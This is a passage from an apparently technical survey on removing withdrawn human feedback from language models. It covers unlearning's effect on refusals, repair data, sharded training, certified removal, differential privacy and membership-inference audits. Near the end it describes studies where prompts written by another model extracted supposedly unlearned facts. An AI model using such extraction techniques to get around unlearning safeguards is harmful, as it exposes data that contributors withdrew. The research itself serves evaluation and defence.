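For Llama 2, the data effect lowers attack success by 23.5 points. The weighted method adds a method effect of another 49 points, which makes the model much safer but also much less like the retrained one, because it has learned to avoid bad answers that a retrained model never learned from. The improvement also depends on the unlearning method. With negative preference optimization, selection and weighting lowered Llama 2's attack success only from 84.0% to 83.1%.

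On UltraFeedback, weighted unlearning gave Llama 3 a reward score of 1.1, compared with −3.3 for retraining and −0.3 for DPO. For Llama 2, DPO scored slightly better than weighted unlearning. Feng and colleagues also found that adding good examples improved their method, and concluded that learning what to avoid does not fully teach a model what to say.

Withdrawing good feedback can still make the model less safe. If $\ell$ is the log-probability of a sound refusal, making that refusal more likely usually raises $J$, so the same formula predicts that unlearning it will lower $J$. A few good examples may also matter far more than the rest, and a developer cannot leave them out of the forget set just because removing them would do harm. If unlearning good examples goes further than retraining would, it teaches the model to avoid answers that the remaining contributors would still support,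 although going further may even be welcome when the examples are harmful.

### Repairing lost safety behaviour

A KL constraint towards the original model can limit side effects, but it also preserves some of the withdrawn feedback's influence. Suppose the original model refuses a borderline request 90% of the time and a retrained model would refuse it 55% of the time. If training gave equal weight to matching each model, with the penalties written as above, the best refusal rate would be the average, 72.5%, and half of the withdrawn feedback's effect would remain.

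The constraint does less harm on prompts where the withdrawn feedback had little influence, because the original and retrained models nearly agree on them. A developer could use attribution scores to identify those prompts and apply the constraint only to them, although errors in the scores would then affect the repair.

Training on retained examples avoids using the original model as the target. When Mushtaq and colleagues added some harmless requests and refusals on other topics to their training data, Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity recovered fully, to 69.5%. Its refusal rate on biased requests rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%, well short of the original 96.5%. Qwen's refusal rate on cybersecurity rose from 13% to 55%, compared with 93% originally. A repair therefore needs to be checked separately for each kind of request.

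If the retained data is not enough, the developer can collect replacement examples. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied which examples help most when only a few are available. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset.

An early test compared four kinds of example: refusals of harmful requests, safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary helpful answers. Refusals of harmful requests improved safety most. The team then compared random selection with "behaviour-aware" selection, which took only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across categories of harm. The harm scores below run from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful).

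| Safety examples added | Random selection | Refusals spread across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Careful selection helped most with 100 to 250 examples and made little difference with 500 or more. Another selection method, which matched refusals to known categories of harm, cut the score by 41% to 1.39 with 100 examples. The abstract gives the increase in training data as 0.05%, but adding 100 examples to 20,000 is an increase of 0.5%.

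A developer who has lost one specialist's refusal examples might therefore need only a few hundred new ones, if they cover the missing categories. However, the experiment added safety data during ordinary fine-tuning, and a model damaged by unlearning may respond differently. Pham and colleagues also found that too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

### Restored behaviour or a substitute

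A repaired model may produce the right refusals for a different reason from the original model. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) points out that specifying the desired answer does not determine which weights change to produce it. So training could teach a model to recognise the wording of the repair examples, with little effect on its responses to other requests.

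Gu and colleagues' tests of refusals suggest that this happens. Their two-stage model kept only about 41% of its "I don't know" answers after a follow-up question. When they instead trained the model's internal activations to match those it produced while refusing, it kept about 75%. On a model unlearned with a different method, the figure was 98%. These refusals expressed missing knowledge rather than an objection to harm, but a developer could test a repair with the same kind of follow-up question.

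Using a substitute can be acceptable, because someone who withdraws feedback has no claim to stop the developer from teaching the same behaviour with other people's data. It becomes a problem when the replacement answers come from the old model, which learned from the withdrawn feedback.

Training on answers sampled from the original policy $\pi_0$ minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\text{constant}.$$

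Training can therefore at best reproduce the original policy on those prompts. In the borderline request example, about 900 of every 1,000 sampled answers would be refusals, and training on them would push the model back towards refusing 90% of the time. If a person rejected unsuitable answers, the remaining ones would be better, but they would still come from the old policy.

A small repair set may have little of this influence, just as Blank and colleagues' smallest set of pairs barely raised sycophancy. But reading the refusals would not reveal what else they might teach the model, since those pairs did not visibly teach sycophancy either.

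The developer can avoid the problem by asking consenting contributors to write the replacements, or by generating them with a model that never learned from the withdrawn feedback, such as a copy saved before the training stage that first used it. That copy may write worse refusals, so people might have to edit them before training.

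## Training methods that make later removal exact or bounded

Approximate unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training lets every record influence every weight. A developer who expects withdrawals can train the system from the start so that each person's feedback reaches only part of it or has only a limited effect on the whole. Both approaches usually reduce accuracy somewhat, even if nobody withdraws.

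### Sharded training

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each record in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange weights or gradients. The developer also divides each shard into slices and trains the shard's model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving the weights before adding each new slice. The system combines the models' predictions by a vote or an average.

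When someone withdraws a record, the developer finds its shard, loads the weights saved just before its slice was added, and retrains from there without the record. The models for the other shards don't change because they were not trained on the record. The removal is exact relative to retraining the whole sharded ensemble without the record, but that ensemble may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

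Most of the saving in computation comes from sharding. With $R$ slices, removing one random record takes on average $\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3R}$ of the computation needed to retrain its shard, so ten slices reduce it only to 70%. Removing a record from the last of ten slices takes about 18%, which is a reason to put the records of people who seem likely to withdraw at the end.

### Reward models grouped by annotator

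For preference data, a developer could keep each annotator's comparisons together in one shard, train one reward model per shard, and average the $S$ models' scores:

$$\bar r(x,y)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} r_k(x,y).$$

Suppose 100,000 comparisons are split into ten equal shards, and one annotator supplied 1,000 of them. If all 1,000 are in one shard, the developer has to retrain one reward model on the 9,000 comparisons that remain there. If they are spread across all ten, the developer has to retrain all ten models on a total of 99,000 comparisons, which takes no less computation than ordinary retraining. Random assignment almost always spreads a busy annotator's comparisons across every shard. Even the five conversations of an average PRISM participant would fall in about four of the ten shards.

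Grouping works only if the annotator does not influence other shards in some other way. Where several people voted on a comparison, each shard should use only its own annotators' votes, because a majority label would combine votes from different shards. The reward models also need to start from a model that was not trained on the annotator's demonstrations.

Sharding saves less retraining as more annotators withdraw. If $K$ annotators in random shards withdraw together, the expected share of the $S$ shards that must be retrained is $1-(1-1/S)^K$. With ten shards, this is 10% for one annotator, 41% for five, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stopped saving time once the number of requests reached about three times the number of shards.

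They also tried concentrating the people most likely to withdraw in a few small shards. This reduced retraining but lowered accuracy on images of house numbers from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that grouping people this way could make predictions less fair, since people whom a model treats badly have more reason to withdraw. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant, FairSISA, that corrects the combined predictions for bias. The survey also notes that this kind of training cannot help with models that are already trained.

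### The accuracy cost of small shards

Each of ten reward models learns from only a tenth of the comparisons. On simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points with 20 shards, but by more than 5 points with more shards. The loss was much larger on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. With 20 shards and 39 removal requests, the share of photographs whose correct category was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, and retraining was only 1.36 times faster.

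Starting from a pretrained model closed most of this gap. When a model trained on ImageNet was adapted to a smaller image dataset, using ten shards lowered top-1 accuracy by about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1 point. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model too, so their drop in accuracy may be closer to this. A developer would still have to measure the drop separately for rare harms and languages, where a tenth of the data could contain almost no examples.

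*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes SISA as rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training pipeline and far more storage. According to *SoK* (2026), another survey, using more shards reduces the compute needed for each removal but gives the developer more models to train and maintain. An ensemble of ten small reward models needs fewer resources than ten complete chatbots, but reinforcement learning would need all ten scores for every answer the policy generates.

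### Certified removal with a Newton step

Certified removal corrects one model instead of retraining part of an ensemble. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) require the corrected model to be statistically close to the retrained reference, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as in the definition of approximate unlearning. They prove this is possible for linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights.

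A Bradley-Terry reward model meets these conditions if the developer freezes the language model and trains only a final linear layer. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the frozen features of an answer and $w$ the weights of that layer, so that the reward is $w^\top\phi(x,y)$. With $d_i=\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})$ for the feature difference in comparison $i$, the loss is

$$L(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-w^\top d_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda n}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

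This is logistic regression on feature differences, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. To remove a forget set $S$, the developer takes one Newton step:

$$w^-=w+H_{-S}^{-1}\Big[\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i(w)+|S|\lambda w\Big].$$

Here $H_{-S}$ is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining comparisons, whereas an ordinary influence estimate uses the Hessian on the full dataset. In the ten-comparison example, the influence estimate for three withdrawn votes was $w=1.011$. The Newton step on the remaining data gives 0.851, which is somewhat closer to the exact value of 0.916 but below it.

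The error left by the step could still reveal information about the removed records. Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random linear term, $b^\top w$, to the loss when they first train the model. More noise hides larger errors but makes the model less accurate. After each removal, the developer adds a bound on the new error to a running total and retrains from scratch once the total exceeds $\sigma\varepsilon/\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The ten-comparison example has no noise or penalty, so its 0.851 has no guarantee. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) instead adds noise to the Newton approximation and compares one Newton step with two.

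Guo and colleagues tested their method on a final layer that used frozen features from a language model to judge whether film reviews were positive. A removal took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining. In a test on a million photographs, supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

Large withdrawals are harder to certify because the worst-case error bound grows roughly with the square of the number of records removed in one step. Removing 100 comparisons at once can therefore use about 10,000 times as much of the error allowance as removing one. Removing them one at a time uses only about 100 times as much but takes 100 steps. Bounds calculated from the actual data are far smaller than these worst-case bounds.

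The method also depends on the features staying frozen. A final layer with 4,096 weights has a Hessian with about 17 million entries, which a computer can invert. A Hessian for the 42 million LoRA weights in Min and colleagues' reward models would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, and the loss would no longer be convex. A linear reward model may be good enough for some purposes. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) found one competitive with a fully fine-tuned reward model based on GPT-2, an old and small language model. But if the frozen features were trained on the withdrawn feedback, correcting the final layer would not remove the feedback's influence on them.

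### Extending the guarantee to the policy

The certificate guarantees that the corrected reward model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one. This guarantee extends to a new policy trained with the corrected reward model, provided that training starts from a model the withdrawn feedback never influenced. Running the same procedure on two nearly indistinguishable reward models cannot make the results easier to tell apart. But the deployed policy was trained with the original reward model, and correcting the reward model does not change the policy's weights. Sharded reward models have the same limitation.

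One design avoids rebuilding the policy. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) sample several answers from a model that has not had preference training, then rank them with the reward model. If a product worked this way, a corrected reward model would take effect immediately, and no policy weights would hold the old preferences. However, the product would need more computation for every reply and could never give an answer better than the best one sampled.

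### Limiting influence in advance

Differential privacy limits how much any record can affect a model in the first place. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in R]+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a result that has a 2% chance when a record is left out has at most about a 5.4% chance when it is included.

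Guo and colleagues point out that a differentially private model already satisfies certified removal if neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one record, so the developer need not change the model when that record is withdrawn. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that this does not count as unlearning, because the record keeps some influence unless $\varepsilon$ is zero, and a model trained with $\varepsilon=0$ could learn nothing. Both claims are mathematically correct. A small fixed bound may reassure a contributor who fears exposure, but it does not remove the contributor's work from the model.

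Much of the research on private preference training protects only the label. It treats the prompt and both answers as public, and compares datasets in which the annotator made opposite choices. This guarantee is weaker for withdrawal, because reversing a label is different from removing the comparison. It also doesn't protect the user who wrote the prompt. Cho and Sun protect the whole record instead, and give the example of a patient who describes their Parkinson's disease and treatment.

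The simplest way to protect a label is randomised response, which keeps it with probability $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ and otherwise reverses it. At $\varepsilon=1$, this reverses 27% of labels. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) studies a "local" version of label privacy, in which the developer sees only labels that are already protected, and a "central" version, in which the developer holds the true labels and protects them during training.

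Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, found a less damaging way to add the noise. Reversing a label in DPO changes the gradient along only one direction, so they randomise only the size and sign of the update in that direction. Let $\psi$ be the size of the ordinary update. Their method replaces it with

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+1},\\[2ex] \psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

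For a pair with $\psi=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the update has size 1.08 and points in the annotator's direction 73% of the time and in the opposite direction 27%. The average is exactly 0.5, so the noise tends to cancel over many comparisons. The guarantee assumes that training uses each comparison once, and a second pass doubles $\varepsilon$.

The table shows how often each model ranked the human-preferred answer higher on test comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues.

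| Model | Standard DPO | Private, $\varepsilon=1$ | Private, $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% |

Since guessing scores 50%, the loss of 5 to 6 points at $\varepsilon=0.5$ is 31% to 45% of the standard models' advantage over chance. DP-SGD, a standard method that protects the whole record by limiting each record's gradient and adding noise to every weight, reached only 55% on Qwen2.5-3B even with a much weaker $\varepsilon$ of 16, and training took six times as long. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026), which used answers from the World Values Survey, also found that simple methods for protecting labels outperformed methods that add noise to gradients.

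The effect on safety is less clear. GPT-4.1, judging helpfulness and harmlessness together, preferred the private model's answer to the standard model's 40% to 49% of the time at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Jiang and colleagues did not test refusals separately, so safety could have declined without showing in those figures. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) reports win rates rising from 53.0% at $\varepsilon=0.1$ to 60.7% at $\varepsilon=2$, but its preference data came from dialogues with a helpful assistant.

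### Protecting a label or a person

An annotator who withdraws usually has many labels to remove. If each label has a limit of $\varepsilon$, a group of $m$ labels has a limit of $m\varepsilon$. For an annotator with 50 labels and $\varepsilon=1$ for each, the chance of a given result could differ by a factor of $e^{50}$, which is too large to be a useful limit.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, set the limit for each person instead. Randomised response must divide a person's $\varepsilon$ among all their labels. At $\varepsilon=3$ and 50 labels, each label gets 0.06, so the method keeps the true label 51.5% of the time and reverses it otherwise, which preserves almost none of the person's judgement.

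Their own method averages the gradient over each person's labels, drops people whose average is far from the others', and adds noise to what is left. They tested it on summaries, with 50 labels from each of 1,800 simulated users. Against the model trained only on demonstrations, a private version of Gemma-2-2B won 39% of comparisons at $\varepsilon=3$ and 63% at $\varepsilon=8$.

At $\varepsilon=3$, preference training made the model worse. At $\varepsilon=8$ it helped, but the bound allows probabilities to differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. A company with many more annotators could get a better trade-off, because the noise needed to hide one person's feedback matters less when averaged over more people.

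### Adapters, checkpoints and provenance records

A form of sharding that takes less computation trains a separate adapter, such as a set of LoRA weights, for each data source and leaves the base model unchanged. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes one such method for recommendation systems, Adapter Partition and Aggregation, which retrains only the adapters that contain withdrawn data and doesn't slow down the finished system. The paper lists poor generalisation, high memory use and poor scaling to large datasets as the method's drawbacks.

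If a supplier withdraws its data, the developer can delete that supplier's adapter. The remaining adapters are exactly what isolated training on the other sources would have produced. If only one annotator withdraws, the developer has to retrain the supplier's adapter without that annotator's data. Neither method works if the adapters were trained together or one after another, because their weights would then depend on one another.

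A developer could also use adapters to shape the policy directly, by training each one with DPO and averaging their weights. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025) averages the weights of models trained on different shards into a single model, so predictions are no slower. That work concerned speech, and averaging might not preserve refusals as well. A developer would need to check whether the combined model still produced refusals that only one adapter had learned.

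Saved checkpoints suit a developer who wants one model and expects few withdrawals. A checkpoint from before preference training is a valid starting point for removing any comparison, as long as the same person's feedback did not influence an earlier stage. Later checkpoints save more retraining but work only for people whose data entered training afterwards. At two bytes per weight, 100 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 1.6 terabytes, whereas 100 adapters the size of Min and colleagues' take about 8.4 gigabytes.

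Adapters and checkpoints are useful only if the developer knows where a person's data went. A provenance record should link each contributor to their demonstrations, individual votes and critiques, and each of those to the shard and training stage that used it. It should also list what the feedback helped to produce, such as revised answers, labels generated by a judge, and models distilled from the policy. These records take up little space, but someone has to create them during training.

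Provenance records create a privacy risk because they make the data easier to trace to a person. A developer could store only a code for each contributor and leave the key with the firm that pays the contributors. Destroying the key would protect identities, but then no one could act on a later withdrawal.

### Rare expertise and minority judgements

Any strong limit on one person's influence also limits what a model can learn from that person alone. Suppose a single toxicologist supplied all the comparisons about a rare kind of poisoning, and training without them has a 5% chance of producing a model that reliably refuses requests about it. With a per-person $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a negligible $\delta$, adding the toxicologist's feedback can raise that chance to at most about 14%. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so it applies to every algorithm that provides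 the guarantee. If ten specialists gave the same feedback, their combined limit would be $\varepsilon=10$, and the model could learn the behavior.

In practice, some methods may lose even more. Zhang and colleagues' method drops a person from an update whenever fewer than half of the sampled users have similar gradients. A careless annotator could fail that test, but so could an expert who spots a danger most people miss. Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency check might separate the two better, because an expert can disagree with others and still give the same answer when someone rewords the question.

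Certified removal works on unusual records, but they are harder to remove. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the digits that needed the largest corrections were oddly shaped, while typical digits needed only small ones. Removing a specialist's comparisons could therefore use up the error allowance quickly and force the developer to retrain.

Sharding by annotator weakens the ensemble on skills that few annotators have. If only one of ten reward models can judge answers in Swahili, and it scores the safe answer 2 points higher while the other nine score both answers equally, the average lead is only 0.2 points. The ensemble then gives the safe answer a 55% chance of being preferred, compared with 88% for that one model alone. A developer could average only the models whose shards contain enough Swahili comparisons, and recount those comparisons after each withdrawal. Training another model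 to choose among the reward models would be riskier, because it would also need retraining if its own training data included the withdrawn feedback.

It also helps to recruit several people for each rare language or kind of harm and to put their feedback in different shards, so that one person's withdrawal affects only one of the models trained on that feedback.

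## Testing that the feedback is gone and safety behaviour remains

After a withdrawal, a developer may want to assure the contributor that it has erased the records, that they no longer influence the model, and that the model is still safe. Each claim can be true while the others are false. A developer could erase every copy of an annotator's comparisons but keep running a policy that learned from them. Careless unlearning could remove the comparisons' influence along with the model's refusals. An unedited model would still pass every safety test it passed before, even though the withdrawn comparisons still influence it.

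Erasure concerns storage, so the developer has to check it by searching its datasets and backups for copies and near-copies of the feedback, and by following the provenance records to any revised answers or labels that the feedback helped to produce. Questioning the model cannot confirm erasure. The other two claims need experiments on the model, and tests for remaining influence usually need the withdrawn records as well. The developer therefore has to run those tests before erasing the last copy, or ask the contributor to supply the records again.

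### What membership inference measures

Researchers use membership inference to estimate whether a record was in a model's training data. A simple test uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text it has trained on. To see how well a test works, researchers score records that were in the training data and records that were not. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random record from the first group as more likely to be training data than a random record from the second. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

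After unlearning, developers often compare the model's losses on the withdrawn records with its losses on records it never trained on. An AUC near 0.5 means the two groups are hard to tell apart. Developers often take this as a sign of forgetting, but it also happens when unlearning has damaged the model so badly that it produces gibberish.

For preference comparisons, the test can use both answers. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, measured how much more training had raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the other one. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, used a logarithmic version, in which $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token:

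$$s=\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big]-\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Apart from the averaging and the factor $\beta$, this is the margin that DPO increases on every training pair, so the test should work well on DPO models. Feng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by users' votes, and their test reached an AUC of 0.93 after DPO. It reached only 0.52 after RLHF with PPO, because the policy never trained on the pairs directly.

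The comparisons had still influenced the PPO model. Its average reward rose from −1.95 to −0.77, compared with −1.04 for the DPO model. If a developer unlearned some comparisons from that policy and then measured a score of 0.52, the result would not show whether unlearning had worked, because the score was already 0.52 beforehand. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports a similarly weak signal after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where the reward does not use the recorded solution. Under the definition in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a comparison counts as training data if either the reward model or the policy used it. The developer should therefore test the reward model separately.

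Tests for whether a DPO model was trained on particular pairs can also perform near chance when the preference is easy to learn. On pairs of film-review texts where the more positive one was always preferred, the AUC for Mistral-7B was 0.56. The model ranked over 90% of the pairs correctly within the first fifth of a pass through the data, so the pairs it had trained on looked much like new ones.

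The AUC can fall even when nobody has removed any data. Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and measured an AUC of 0.80. When they added synthetic pairs that taught the model to withhold private identifiers, the AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.63, although not for every kind of pair. In a smaller model, the same additions lowered accuracy on held-out harmlessness pairs from 46.1% to as low as 42.7%. Further training after a withdrawal could therefore both hide the withdrawn records from a membership test and change the model's safety.

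A high score can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could guess which answer an annotator had preferred, and they point out that a correct guess does not prove a leak. If the annotator preferred a refusal over instructions for fraud, the attacker would probably guess correctly even with a model that had never trained on the comparison.

More powerful tests, such as LiRA, compare the model with many reference models, some trained with the record and some without. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that LiRA can succeed on pretrained language models, and *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* adapts it to preference data. But *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that a far smaller share of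 the records LiRA flags were actually used in training when the model generalises well and few of the records tested were used. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank records. A ranking could help a developer choose which records to examine first, but it would be weak evidence about whether the model was trained on any one preference comparison.

### The reference-gated audit

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, asked whether a membership test gives the right answer on a model that the removed records are known not to have influenced. They used two collections of text, ArxivMIA and BookMIA, and two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In each run they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on 800 of them. The second copy serves as the reference for a model retrained without the other 200. They repeated this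 with three random seeds.

The researchers score membership by dividing a record's loss under the tested model by its loss under the base model, which allows for some texts being harder to predict than others. They accept a comparison group only if the retrained models' average AUC against it is between 0.45 and 0.55. ArxivMIA met this criterion, at 0.474 for Llama and 0.473 for Qwen, but BookMIA did not, at 0.122 and 0.257. An AUC of 0.257 separates two groups as well as 0.743 does, so the test detected a clear difference between BookMIA and the 200 records even though the retrained model had never been fine-tuned on those records.

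The error came from the comparison group. BookMIA labels books by whether the base model probably saw them in its original training. Gulati and Wunder had drawn the 200 records from books labelled as seen and the comparison records from books labelled as unseen, so the test partly measured differences between the two sets of books. When they replaced the comparison records with unused records from the books labelled as seen, Qwen's AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this correction after seeing the first result and did not repeat it for Llama. The base models had scored about 0.46 before any fine-tuning, so checking them alone would not have revealed the problem.

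A developer could easily repeat this mistake with preference data. If the annotator who withdraws is a Swahili specialist, comparing their labels with randomly chosen unused labels, mostly in English, would partly measure the difference between languages. The comparison group should match the withdrawn records in language, subject and labelling guidelines, and the developer has to set it aside before training.

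A valid membership test cannot distinguish forgetting from damage, so the audit also measures how far the loss moved and where. Let $L(P)$ be a model's average loss on a set of records $P$, and let $S$ be the forget set. The targeted shift is

$$T(P)=\frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}(P)-L_{\text{original}}(P)}{L_{\text{retrained}}(S)-L_{\text{original}}(S)}.$$

The targeted shift is the change in loss on the forget set after unlearning, as a fraction of the change that retraining would produce. If retraining raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.4 and unlearning raises it to 2.3, the targeted shift is 0.75.

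To learn how much movement to expect without any deletion, Gulati and Wunder measured several controls:

| Procedure | Records removed? | Shift, ArxivMIA | Shift, BookMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original training with new randomness | No | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Update the original model on 200 new records | No | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retrain without the records | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrain, then apply the same update | Yes | 0.911 | 0.947 |

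On ArxivMIA, an ordinary update moved the loss 13% of the way to the retrained value without removing anything. A developer who unlearns some feedback and updates the model in the same release could mistake the effect of the update for forgetting.

An unlearned model passes the audit if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The shift on the forget set is at least 0.5, and the shift on the retain set is no more than 0.2 in either direction.
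- Perplexity on retained and held-out text is at most 10% higher than the original model's.
- The unlearning run finishes without numerical failure.

The same model must meet every condition, because an average over seeds can hide individual failures. With one setting of gradient ascent, the averages met the limits for shift and perplexity, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test.

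On ArxivMIA with Llama, all three retrained models passed. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, negative preference optimization and SCRUB failed at every setting the researchers tried. SCRUB trains a student model to match the original on retained data and differ from it on the forget set. In one sweep of gradient ascent, four of the seven strengths gave average AUCs in the accepted range but multiplied perplexity on retained text by between 13 and 49 million. A developer who checked only membership would have approved models that could no longer predict text.

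The experiments used text records and small models trained with low-rank adapters, so they do not show that these methods always fail. The retrained models were also trained for 150 steps and the originals for 186, which may account for some of the difference between them. Perplexity does not measure safety, because a model can still predict ordinary text well after it has stopped refusing harmful requests. A developer applying the audit to human feedback would therefore have to add tests of refusals and honesty.

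### Recovering what a model seemed to have forgotten

Even a comparison with a retrained model can miss remaining influence if the test questions are too easy to evade. *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, published by Microsoft Research on 30 November 2026, summarises *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about the invented authors in TOFU, then applied four unlearning methods to try to remove the facts about two of them. Several methods scored above 0.91 on forget quality, which measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions matches that of a model trained without them.

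The team then used another language model to write and refine prompts to extract the facts. These prompts succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time after unlearning, compared with 87.5% before. The methods had kept the facts out of answers to the standard questions but made them only slightly harder to recover.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution. A judge model classified whether each answer revealed the facts, and partial leaks counted as successes. The researchers checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the judge model's classification on seven. The attacks covered only 40 questions. Asking those questions plainly in seven other languages produced a leak only about 3% of the time.

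Earlier work had suggested the same thing. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an attacker some of the supposedly forgotten facts and found that models could recover 88% of their original accuracy on the others. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese report on research that Anthropic published in November, 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", concludes that a model's failure to produce an answer does not show that training on that answer no longer affects the model.

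Results also depend on how the test is run. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that suppressed knowledge often returned during a conversation, and *Leak@k* found that it returned when researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely words. An answer with a 2% chance of appearing in each sample has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 samples. The same is true of harmful answers, so a safety test should sample each prompt several times.

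Recovery tests need a retrained model for comparison, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison for models that answer questions about images. Of the questions the models seemed to have forgotten, unlearned models answered 25% correctly in every reordering of the options, compared with 6% for the retrained model. The 19-point difference is better evidence of remaining influence than the 25% alone.

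The comparison is even more important for refusals, because a retrained model can still learn them from other people's examples. If clever prompting brings back a refusal that unlearning had suppressed, the refusal may come from feedback the developer is entitled to keep. Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *RESTOR*, similarly distinguish forgetting data from returning to the state the model would have been in without it, and found that some algorithms forget the data but don't restore that state.

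### Auditing the method and the provider

An auditor can also test the unlearning method itself. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) trained models on the retained data plus a random half of some candidate batches, unlearned that half, and tried to guess from each resulting model which batches had been in its training data. If the method is close to retraining, the guesses should be little better than chance. If they are often right, they give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, the number that limits how far an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one.

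The bounds were usually close to zero for methods with proven guarantees. On images, gradient ascent followed by training on the retained data gave a bound of about 80, too large for the corresponding guarantee to be meaningful. A method with a proof for convex losses gave 142.5 when applied to a neural network, whose loss is not convex. A developer who uses certified removal outside its assumptions could get a similarly poor result.

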